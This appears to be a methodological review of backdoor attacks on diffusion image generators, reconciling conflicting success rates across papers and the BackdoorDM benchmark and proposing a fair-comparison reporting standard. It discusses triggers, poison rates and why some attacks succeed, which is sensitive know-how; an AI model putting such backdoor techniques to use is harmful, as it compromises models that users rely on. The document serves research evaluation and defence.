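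Experimenters who report the highest success rate measured during training also tend to overstate the true rate, because the measurements are noisy. Suppose a model's true success rate stays at 90 per cent for 50 epochs, and they test it on 100 new images after each epoch. The highest of the 50 measured rates would typically be about 96 per cent. They can avoid this bias by choosing the stopping point with one set of triggered images and measuring the reported rate on another.

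## Conflicting results for the same attack

At a 5 per cent poison rate on CIFAR-10, with the hat as the target, Han and colleagues report that UIBDiffusion succeeds 100 per cent of the time and VillanDiffusion 56 per cent. Truong and Le ran the same two attacks to compare them with TooBad, and got 16 per cent for UIBDiffusion and 38 per cent for VillanDiffusion, which reverses the ranking. Both papers list the same learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and kind of sampler.

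The next table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with the average mean squared error (MSE) and structural similarity (SSIM). A dash means the paper doesn't give the value as a number.

| Attack | Poison rate | Published with | ASR | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIBDiffusion | 5% | UIBDiffusion | 100% | 0.0017 and 0.0023 | 0.99 |
| UIBDiffusion | 5% | TooBad | 16% | 0.187 | 0.17 |
| UIBDiffusion | 10% | UIBDiffusion | 100% | — | 0.99 |
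| UIBDiffusion | 10% | TooBad | 74% | 0.049 | 0.75 |
| VillanDiffusion | 5% | UIBDiffusion | 56% | — | 0.69 |
| VillanDiffusion | 5% | TooBad | 38% | 0.083 | 0.54 |
| VillanDiffusion | 10% | TooBad | 96% | 0.0043 | 0.99 |

The first row has two MSEs because Han and colleagues generated two triggers, each using a different image classifier. Both triggers had a 100 per cent success rate.

### The smaller disagreement, over VillanDiffusion

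The two results for VillanDiffusion are easier to reconcile. Chou and colleagues list an average MSE of 0.0799 at a 5 per cent poison rate and 0.00433 at 10 per cent, using the stop sign trigger, the hat target and the stochastic sampler. Truong and Le got 0.0825 and 0.0043 with the same trigger and target. The older figures come from BadDiffusion, but Chou and colleagues derive BadDiffusion as a special case of VillanDiffusion, so the match is a good sign that Truong and Le's re-run worked.

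Their 38 per cent success rate is lower than this MSE would suggest. If every image were either an exact copy or a complete miss, this MSE would mean that 66 per cent were hats, so the strictness of the success rule probably matters. If the 56 per cent means 9 successes out of 16 images, a model with a true rate of 38 per cent would produce at least that many about one time in nine. Using the same success rule and a few thousand images might remove most of the gap between the two rates.

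A third group, Lin and colleagues, re-ran VillanDiffusion in their benchmark and got a worse result at a 10 per cent poison rate. Their average MSE was 0.03, about seven times Truong and Le's. They used a different target image, a cat, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a 10 per cent poison rate may not be enough in every setting.

### What the two papers state

The table compares the settings behind the UIBDiffusion and VillanDiffusion results.

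| Setting | Tests for UIBDiffusion | Tests for TooBad |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Google's CIFAR-10 DDPM | a pre-trained DDPM, not named |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Fine-tuning | 50 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Sampler | stochastic, 1,000 steps | stochastic, 1,000 steps |
| Trigger for VillanDiffusion | not named in the written settings | stop sign |
| Trigger for UIBDiffusion | newly generated | generated again from the published description |
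| Strength of that trigger | reported only as a distance between images | not stated |
| Success rule | not stated | "low distance", without a number |
| Images behind the ASR | not stated | not stated |
| Separately trained models | not stated | 3 |
| Program version and random seeds | not stated | not stated |

The first half of the table describes ordinary fine-tuning, and the two groups agree on almost all of it. Most of the differences and gaps concern the trigger and the measurement. Han and colleagues do state that they computed MSE and SSIM from 10,000 images in their tests of different samplers, but they don't mention ASR there.

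### Thresholds, samples and seeds

A different threshold can't explain the gap for UIBDiffusion, because the average MSEs, which don't depend on a threshold, also differ by a factor of about 80 to 110. The averages also limit the success rates each group could have reported using the same threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, at least 77 per cent of Han and colleagues' images would count as successes, compared with at most 24 per cent of Truong and Le's, assuming that Truong and Le's failed images were on average no further from the hat than an unpoisoned model's. With a threshold of 0.05, the limits are at least 95 per cent and at most 28 per cent.

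The small sample doesn't explain the conflicting results either, because a model with a true rate of 16 per cent would produce a hat in all 16 images only about once in five trillion sets of 16.

Differences between training runs deserve more attention, since BadDiffusion's results at this poison rate seem to vary a great deal. Truong and Le averaged three models, so even if two failed completely, the third can't have succeeded more than about half the time. Han and colleagues needed a separately trained model for each of their two triggers, and both models apparently succeeded about 99 per cent of the time. If all five models came from the same distribution, Han and colleagues would have the best two one time in ten.

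However, Truong and Le's test of UIBDiffusion on faces gave 19 per cent at a 5 per cent poison rate and 71 per cent at 10 per cent, close to the 16 and 74 per cent on CIFAR-10. Unlucky random seeds would have had to affect both experiments, so a consistent difference in the trigger or the program seems more likely.

Han and colleagues also report results for a second target, the shoe, with 100 per cent success and an MSE of 0.0027 at a 5 per cent poison rate. But the same table lists an MSE of 0.2405 and an SSIM of 0.0000474 for the unpoisoned model, which are the values for the hat in Chou and colleagues' tables. Those tables give 0.338 and 0.000169 for the shoe. Someone may have copied that row from the hat experiment, or the whole table may describe the hat. Until that is clear, the shoe results are weak support for Han and colleagues' figure and weak evidence that the attack also works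 on another target.

### How strong was the trigger?

Han and colleagues compared photographs with and without UIBDiffusion's trigger and found that no pixel value changed by more than 0.04, compared with 0.47 for an earlier, visible trigger. They also found that a stronger trigger succeeded after fewer epochs, so a result for UIBDiffusion is hard to interpret without knowing the trigger's strength. At the higher of two strengths, they report 100 per cent success with 2 per cent of the data poisoned, "although not all the sampled target images have high quality", which suggests that they counted imperfect hats as successes. Truong and Le measured 2 per cent success for UIBDiffusion at the same poison rate.

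There is also a mathematical limit on what a faint trigger can do. Ordinary starting noise has a standard deviation of 1 at every pixel value, and a model has to detect a much smaller shift underneath it. Let τ be the trigger as added to the noise, and let its overall size be

d = √(Σᵢ τᵢ²)

The best possible test multiplies each noise value by the trigger's value at that position, adds up the products and divides by d. The result follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for ordinary noise and on d for triggered noise. No generator can separate the two kinds of noise better than this, because they differ in nothing else. If f is the untriggered target rate, then

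ASR ≤ Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(f))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The limit follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma and holds for any poison rate and any amount of training.

The table applies it to the published trigger sizes. TooBad's trigger size is the maximum its settings allow, with changes of up to 0.15 in one fifth of the 3,072 values.

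| Trigger | Size d | Lowest possible untriggered rate if ASR is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| UIBDiffusion, as published | 1.80 | 70% |
| UIBDiffusion, doubled | 3.60 | 10% |
| TooBad, maximum | 3.72 | 8% |
| Earlier visible trigger | 6.21 | 0.005% |

At the published trigger size of 1.80, a UIBDiffusion model could reach 99 per cent only if it also drew the hat for 70 per cent of ordinary inputs. Han and colleagues' models can't have done that, since their Fréchet inception distance (FID) was 19.0 and 19.6, slightly better than the unpoisoned model's 20.3. The trigger in their test noise was therefore probably larger, perhaps because of the pixel scale. If they measured the trigger on a scale from 0 to 1 but generated images on a scale from −1 to 1, its size in the noise would be 3.60. Even at that size, a model could reach 99 per cent only if it drew the hat for at least one in ten ordinary inputs.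 Either their program enlarged the trigger further, the test noise differed in some other way, or the model produced many hats without the trigger.

If Truong and Le added a smaller trigger to the noise than Han and colleagues did, a much lower success rate would be expected. But Truong and Le's figures suggest that the trigger was larger than 1.80, because at that size their 74 per cent success at a 10 per cent poison rate would require an untriggered rate of at least 12 per cent.

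The same limit applies to TooBad. Its reported 98 per cent success at a 5 per cent poison rate implies that at least about 5 per cent of ordinary images were hats, unless the program added a larger trigger than the settings describe. Truong and Le mention that a backdoored model may occasionally produce the target without the trigger, but they check for this mainly with FID, which can miss a rate of 5 per cent. Counting the hats among ordinary images would test the claims for both attacks.

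### A regenerated trigger and a modified program

Truong and Le write that they followed the published settings to generate UIBDiffusion's trigger, so they probably used a different trigger from Han and colleagues. The published algorithm takes several inputs, including two limits on the size of the perturbation, the number of training epochs and the number of images. The paper doesn't give their values, so anyone working from it alone has to choose them.

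A poorly generated trigger could explain much of the gap. Han and colleagues tried an older kind of faint noise that succeeded only 43.75 per cent of the time, though they don't state the poison rate for that test. Truong and Le's rate is even lower, at 16 per cent.

The training program may also have handled the trigger differently. VillanDiffusion pastes its trigger over part of a photograph x, while UIBDiffusion adds faint noise to the whole photograph:

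VillanDiffusion: r = M · g + (1 − M) · x

UIBDiffusion: r = x + ε · τ

M is 1 where the trigger g covers the photograph and 0 elsewhere, and ε is the strength. If a program written for VillanDiffusion received a trigger that covers every pixel, M would be 1 everywhere and the photograph would disappear from the training example. Truong and Le changed this step for TooBad so that its trigger blends into the whole image, but they don't describe what they did for UIBDiffusion. They may well have used the correct formula, which could be checked in their training program.

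### The opposite disagreement on score-based models

The two groups also disagree about UIBDiffusion on score-based models, but there the re-run gave much better results than the original.

| Poison rate | Published with UIBDiffusion | Published with TooBad |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | — | 0% |
| 50% | 12% | 65% |
| 70% | 29% | 69% |
| 90% | 34% | — |
| 98% | 82% | — |

Han and colleagues fine-tuned these models for 100 epochs, while Truong and Le's general setting is 50, so a longer schedule doesn't explain Truong and Le's higher rates. Han and colleagues' success rate also rises gradually, whereas Truong and Le's jumps from 0 to 65 per cent when the poison rate goes from 45 to 50 per cent, then barely changes. Truong and Le's VillanDiffusion results show a similar jump, from 0 to 70 per cent. The MSEs printed beside the rates at 50 and 70 per cent are also implausibly high, so these rows need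 checking before anyone relies on them.

Truong and Le got a lower success rate on the DDPM and a higher one on the score-based model. If the rates are correct, the re-run wasn't simply unfair to UIBDiffusion. Several differences between the two programs would explain this pattern better than a single mistake would.

### Tuning one attack and not the other

Researchers who propose a new attack usually spend months on it and much less time on the attacks they compare it with. They look for the error when their own attack fails, but they have less reason to investigate when a competing attack fails, because that is the result they hoped for. A bug in the comparison can therefore go unnoticed even when everyone works honestly.

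Trying more settings for one attack also gives it an advantage. Suppose two attacks are equally good, and their measured success varies between settings with a standard deviation of 10 points. If an author reports the best of ten settings for one attack but runs the other only at its default setting, the first will typically look about 15 points better.

Both papers contain examples of this imbalance. Han and colleagues tried several triggers, strengths and targets for UIBDiffusion, but trained VillanDiffusion for 50 epochs, half as long as Chou and colleagues had. When Chou and colleagues tested VillanDiffusion with deterministic samplers, it had an MSE of 0.025 for the hat target at a 5 per cent poison rate. That corresponds to a success rate of about 90 per cent if every image was either an exact copy of the target or a complete miss. They report identical figures for five sampler settings,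 so this may be only one result. The sampler differed as well, so training length may not fully explain the lower rates of 56 and 38 per cent. Neither later paper tested VillanDiffusion in the configuration Chou and colleagues had chosen.

Truong and Le tested VillanDiffusion with its default stop sign trigger, while TooBad searches for a trigger that suits the model. They write in their introduction that eyeglasses might work much better than a stop sign with the same training. The default is a reasonable baseline because choosing the trigger well is TooBad's main idea. But a second baseline, using the best of several visible triggers, would show how much of TooBad's lead comes from its search and how much from a weak default.

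Researchers can compare attacks by giving each one the same amount of tuning, such as ten trial runs, instead of the same schedule. They can then measure each attack's chosen setting on newly trained models.

### How to find the cause

The easiest test would be for Truong and Le to generate images from one of Han and colleagues' trained models, using Han and colleagues' trigger file but their own sampling program. If the model produced hats nearly every time, the conflicting results would come from how the two groups made their triggers or trained their models. If it didn't, the two groups' programs must apply the trigger or generate images differently.

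A fuller test would combine both groups' triggers with both training programs:

- If Han and colleagues' trigger works in both programs and Truong and Le's in neither, the cause is trigger generation.
- If both triggers work in Han and colleagues' program and fail in the other, the cause is the program.
- If Han and colleagues' trigger works only in their own program, the two may depend on each other, for example because the program changes the trigger's strength.

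Training three models for each of the four combinations requires 12 runs. At about 2 hours per run, the experiment would take roughly 24 hours on hardware like Truong and Le's. For each model, the testers should publish the MSE of every triggered image, the size of the trigger in the noise and the share of hats among ordinary images.

Han and colleagues promise in their abstract to release their triggers and code, and Chou and colleagues link to their code on GitHub. A full comparison would also need Truong and Le's version of UIBDiffusion and the trigger they generated.

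Until someone runs such a test, a paper that cites UIBDiffusion's 100 per cent at a 5 per cent poison rate should also cite the 16 per cent. Averaging them to 58 per cent would be misleading, because neither group observed a figure close to that. VillanDiffusion's result for the hat at a 10 per cent poison rate is much safer to use, since Truong and Le's average MSE nearly matches the one in Chou and colleagues' tables.

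## What a shared benchmark settles

One way to resolve conflicting results is for a single group to run all the attacks with the same program, as Lin and colleagues did in BackdoorDM (NeurIPS 2025). A shared program can test attacks of the same type on the same data and score them the same way. But each attack still needs its own training settings, so a poor score can come from unsuitable settings as easily as from a weak attack.

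### Nine attacks in one program

BackdoorDM contains nine attacks and four defences, and covers all five kinds of target, from fixed images to styles. A patch in the corner and a cat in place of a dog need different success rules, so the benchmark does not rank all nine attacks together. Readers can directly compare only attacks with the same kind of target.

Lin and colleagues report specificity, utility and efficiency together for each attack, which allows a clear comparison between two attacks that turn a dog into a cat. EvilEdit took about 17 seconds and BadT2I almost 4 hours, roughly 800 times as long. EvilEdit also did better on data usage, attack success and preservation, so it ranks ahead of BadT2I however much weight a reader gives to speed or success. The ranking could still change with another model or better settings for BadT2I.

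The benchmark results below are from the February 2025 version of the paper. The NeurIPS version has three visualization tools instead of two. AlphaNeural's copy of the released results contains the same patch scores.

### Four attacks on CIFAR-10

The clearest comparison of fixed-image attacks uses CIFAR-10, a 10 per cent poison rate and a cat as the target. InviBackdoor is the benchmark's name for the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*. The table gives the average mean squared error (MSE) of the triggered images and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of the ordinary ones.

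| Attack | MSE | FID |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 18.21 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 13.50 |
| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 19.71 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 58.19 |

BadDiffusion comes closest to the target, and VillanDiffusion produces the best ordinary images. Both beat TrojDiff and InviBackdoor on both measures.

The difference in MSE between BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion is probably too small to matter. In Chou and colleagues' tests on faces, an unattacked model had an MSE of 0.385 against the target image of a cat. If failed attacks have about the same MSE here and successful ones copy the target exactly, BadDiffusion would have succeeded 95 per cent of the time and VillanDiffusion 92 per cent. Retraining either model could easily reverse this three-point gap.

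The difference in FID is more interesting, because BadDiffusion is a special case of VillanDiffusion. The two should give nearly the same results on this kind of model when the trigger, target, sampler and training are the same. Yet VillanDiffusion's FID is better by 4.7 to 5.3 points at all five poison rates that Lin and colleagues tested. A gap this steady is unlikely to be chance, and the two methods probably differ in some default setting, such as the sampler or the length of training. If so, the benchmark measures the effect of that setting as well as the attack.

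TrojDiff's score is also hard to compare because it used a different trigger, while the settings for the other three attacks list the grey box. Truong and Le found that some triggers work much better than others with the same training, so part of TrojDiff's higher MSE may come from its trigger. Running BadDiffusion with TrojDiff's trigger would show how much.

The text-to-image version of VillanDiffusion has an MSE of 0.001, a twentieth of BadDiffusion's, but the two don't belong in the same ranking because they were tested under different conditions. The text version's "data usage" is 100 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for BadDiffusion, and it ran on Stable Diffusion with a trigger in the prompt and a different set of training images. BadDiffusion's MSE falls to 0.000026, far below the text version's, when its poison rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The text version's low score is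 therefore no evidence that a trigger in the prompt works better than one in the noise.

### InviBackdoor's two sets of results

InviBackdoor comes last in the benchmark but did very well in its original paper. Li and colleagues reported an average MSE of 0.0031 on CIFAR-10, about a thirtieth of the benchmark's figure, and an FID of 11.76. They used half the benchmark's poison rate and a different target, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but their other experiments come closer to the benchmark's conditions.

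| Source | Conditions | MSE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, main result | 5% poison rate, hat, 400 epochs from scratch | 0.0031 | 11.76 |
| Original | cat, same limit on trigger strength | 0.00001 | 12.56 |
| Original | 10% poison rate, pre-trained model, 30 epochs of fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 8.22 |
| Benchmark | 10% poison rate, cat | 0.095 | 58.19 |

The attack did better with the cat than in the main result, and it also did better at a 10 per cent poison rate with fine-tuning, so neither change alone explains the failure in the benchmark. The two together might, but it would be surprising if they raised the MSE several thousandfold.

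Li and colleagues also tested two sampling changes that can weaken other attacks. Clipping during sampling raised the MSE only from 0.0031 to 0.0035 at a 5 per cent poison rate, and switching to DPM-Solver left it at 0.0031. After five more epochs of training on clean data to try to remove the backdoor, the MSE was only 0.007.

A stochastic sampler is a more likely cause of the high MSE. Li and colleagues derived the attack's correction to the noise estimate for a deterministic sampler. When the sampling steps are small, it is approximately

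√(1 − ᾱₜ) · δ

where δ is the trigger. This is twice BadDiffusion's correction. If the benchmark generated all its images with a stochastic sampler, it tested InviBackdoor under conditions for which the attack was not designed, and BadDiffusion under the right ones.

But the sampler can't easily explain InviBackdoor's FID of 58.19, because the ordinary images contain no trigger and the other three attacks have FIDs under 20. Differences in how the two groups calculated FID also seem too small to explain it. BadDiffusion's FID in the benchmark is about twice the 8.89 that Chou and colleagues reported for the hat at a 20 per cent poison rate. Doubling InviBackdoor's original 11.76 gives about 24, still far below 58. The training probably went wrong or was too short.

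InviBackdoor is especially sensitive to its training settings because it learns the trigger and the backdoor together. It alternates between improving the trigger for the current model and training the model on the current trigger. If one changes too quickly, the other may not keep up. Training is also slow. Li and colleagues needed about three days for 400 epochs on one graphics card. On CelebA-HQ, training took about 12 days. A benchmark covering nine attacks therefore has good reason to shorten this training.

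The trigger also needs checking. The benchmark's settings list a grey box as the trigger for one attack, even though that attack learns an invisible trigger. The entry may be an unused default, but if the program used the box instead of the learned trigger, it tested a different attack.

Running the benchmark's program with the original paper's main settings (the hat, a 5 per cent poison rate and 400 epochs from scratch) would help narrow this down. An MSE near 0.003 would show that the program works and that the benchmark's different settings caused the poor result. An MSE near 0.1 would point to an error in the program or an important setting missing from the original paper. Until then, the benchmark's figures describe one implementation of InviBackdoor and are weak evidence about the method.

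### A patch attack on a damaged model

The patch results raise a similar problem. BadT2I's attacker controls the training, while BiBadDiff's attacker only supplies images with false captions. If BiBadDiff does much worse, that doesn't necessarily mean that poisoning the data alone is a weak attack.

The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion v1.5, including clean accuracy and the preservation rate (PSR), with GPT-4o as the judge.

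| Attack | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 99.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| BiBadDiff | 34.1% | 19.5% | 25.7% |

BiBadDiff produces the patch about a third as often. But without a trigger, its model also leaves out four fifths of what the user asked for, and its FID is 105, which is very poor. Because the model works so badly in ordinary use, its failure to produce the patch is weak evidence about the attack. An attacker also couldn't expect users to adopt such a model.

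Lin and colleagues attribute the poor result to their prompts, which are full descriptions and more complex than the short class-name prompts in BiBadDiff's original tests.

BadT2I's model handled full descriptions and started from the same version of Stable Diffusion, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation. A more complete explanation is that fine-tuning made BiBadDiff's model worse at following such prompts. If nearly all its training captions were just class names, the model may have lost some of its ability to draw scenes with several objects. That could happen even if every caption were correct, so the false labels would have had little to do with the damage.

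Two models and two sets of prompts would be enough to test this. Testers would train one model on BiBadDiff's poisoned data and the other on the same images with correct captions, keeping the training schedule the same. They would then give both models one set of short prompts and one set of full descriptions.

- If both models fail on the full descriptions but do well on the short prompts, the fine-tuning data are too narrow.
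- If only the poisoned model fails, the poisoning itself causes the damage.
- If both models fail on all prompts, the training settings are probably at fault.

Even a well-trained model might never reach 99.6 per cent with BiBadDiff. BadT2I always pairs its trigger with the patch during training, whereas BiBadDiff gives poisoned images the caption of an ordinary class, and the dataset may also contain correctly labelled images of that class without the patch. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 images captioned "A photo of a dog" have the patch. A model that learned this mixture accurately would draw the patch in about 30 per cent of its images for that caption. A rate of 34.1 per cent could then mean that the model had learned the poisoned data well. To judge this, readers would need to know what share of the training images with the target caption had the patch.

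Testers should also count patches in images from prompts that don't use the target caption. If about a third of those had a patch too, the 34.1 per cent would mean that the model had learned to draw patches but not to link them to the caption.

### What the shared program leaves open

A shared program avoids some of the problems of comparing separate papers. Within one type of attack, every FID comes from the same calculation, and the same judge scores every patch attack, so readers don't have to wonder whether one group counted blurred hats as successes and another rejected them. Anyone who doubts a result can also run the released program with different settings, which is much easier than reconstructing nine attacks from nine papers.

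The program does not choose good settings for each attack. InviBackdoor may need a longer schedule and a deterministic sampler, and BiBadDiff may need more varied captions. Using the original defaults is reasonable, but defaults that suit one model or dataset may fail on another. The main fixed-image comparison also uses only one target and one poison rate. It gives one score per attack and does not show how much that score varies between separately trained models.

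Even a small change of model can have a large effect. AlphaNeural's copy of the released results includes two attacks on both Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.0.

| Attack | Model | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, patch | v1.5 | 99.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| BadT2I, patch | v2.0 | 67.7% | 90.9% | 67.1% |
| RickRolling, dog to cat | v1.5 | 96.8% | 83.4% | 5.5% |
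| RickRolling, dog to cat | v2.0 | 83.7% | 85.2% | 8.5% |

BadT2I succeeds on 99.6 per cent of images on Stable Diffusion v1.5 but fails on nearly a third on v2.0. On v2.0, its trigger also removes much more of the requested scene, although the model follows ordinary prompts slightly better. With only one score for each version, it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the model and how much from a less successful training run. The 99.6 per cent result comes from one trained copy of v1.5 and may not apply to other versions.

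Stable Diffusion v1.5 dates from 2022, and newer models differ from it more than v2.0 does. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests a defence on v1.5, the larger Stable Diffusion XL, and Stable Diffusion v3.5, which uses a different kind of network, a diffusion transformer. The paper tests each attack with 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 triggered prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by real users. Two of the five attacks, MasqLoRA and STEBA, were published in 2026, too late for BackdoorDM to include them.

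The main measure is how accurately the defence detects triggered prompts. Detection accuracy can't replace an attack success rate, because it doesn't show how many of those prompts produced the target.

*PEPPER* (2025), another paper on defences, directly tests how attacks behave with different prompts. It keeps the original model, trigger and target of each attack. Its long-prompt test uses 100 captions from MS-COCO and reports success rates as judged by both CLIP and a GPT model. Using two judges helps show whether a result depends on the judge. With one image per caption, however, a success rate near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

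These two papers share only two attacks, EvilEdit and RickRolling, and they use different prompts and main measures. This makes it hard to use their results to extend BackdoorDM's tables to newer models. No later shared benchmark for backdoored image generators seems to have replaced BackdoorDM.

### A minimum report for comparing two attacks

A fair comparison should begin by reproducing one published result for each attack under its original conditions. For InviBackdoor, this would mean getting an MSE close to 0.003 for the hat before testing the attack on the cat. If the reproduction fails, the experimenters should report the failure and leave the attack out of the ranking until they find the cause.

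They can then test both attacks under the same conditions. The following items should be the same for both attacks, or the report should explain why they differ.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | whether the attacker can change the data, the training program or the finished model |
| Model and data | the exact model version, the dataset and the number of training examples |
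| Trigger and target | the files or words used, and the size of a noise trigger as it enters the sampler |
| Sampling | the sampler, its randomness setting, the number of steps and any clipping |
| Success rule | the MSE threshold and pixel scale, or the judge's exact version and question |
| Test inputs | where they come from and how many there are |
| Tuning | how many trial runs each attack received |

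Some of these conditions can't always be the same for both attacks. An attack that learns its own trigger can't use the grey box instead without becoming a different attack. In that case, researchers can try several ordinary triggers for the other attack and use the best one, allowing both attacks the same number of trial runs. An attack designed for a deterministic sampler raises a similar problem, and the simplest solution is to test both attacks with both deterministic and stochastic samplers.

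The results for each attack should include:

- the number of poisoned examples, whether they replaced clean ones, and how often the model trained on them;
- the total time, including any search for a trigger;
- the number of successes for every separately trained model;
- the number of target images when the same model receives no trigger, and when an unattacked model receives one;
- image quality, next to that of a clean model with the same extra training;
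- success at three or more poison rates, including one at which at least one attack often fails.

For object, patch and style targets, the report also needs to compare the judge's verdicts with people's and measure how much of the requested scene remains in the image. Anyone reanalysing the results will need the trained models, the triggers and the score of every image.

The number of models to train depends on the size of the difference between the attacks. Suppose the success rate of each attack varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With R models per attack, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between the two averages is

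t · 10 · √(2/R)

The factor t corrects for estimating the variation from only a few models. It is 2.78 for three models per attack, 2.31 for five and 2.10 for ten.

| Models per attack | Margin of error for the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 23 points |
| 5 | about 15 points |
| 10 | about 9 points |

Three models per attack are enough to confirm a gap as large as the 60 points between TooBad and VillanDiffusion at a 5 per cent poison rate, but not a gap of 10 points, however many images each model generates.

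The training time is manageable for CIFAR-10. Two attacks, three poison rates and five models per setting require 30 training runs, and five clean models with the same fine-tuning bring the total to 35. At about 2 hours per run, as in TooBad's experiments, this takes about 70 hours on one machine. With InviBackdoor's original schedule, its 15 runs alone would take about 45 days on the graphics card that Li and colleagues used. For such an attack, testing fewer poison rates with the full schedule would be better than shortening the training until the attack no longer works.
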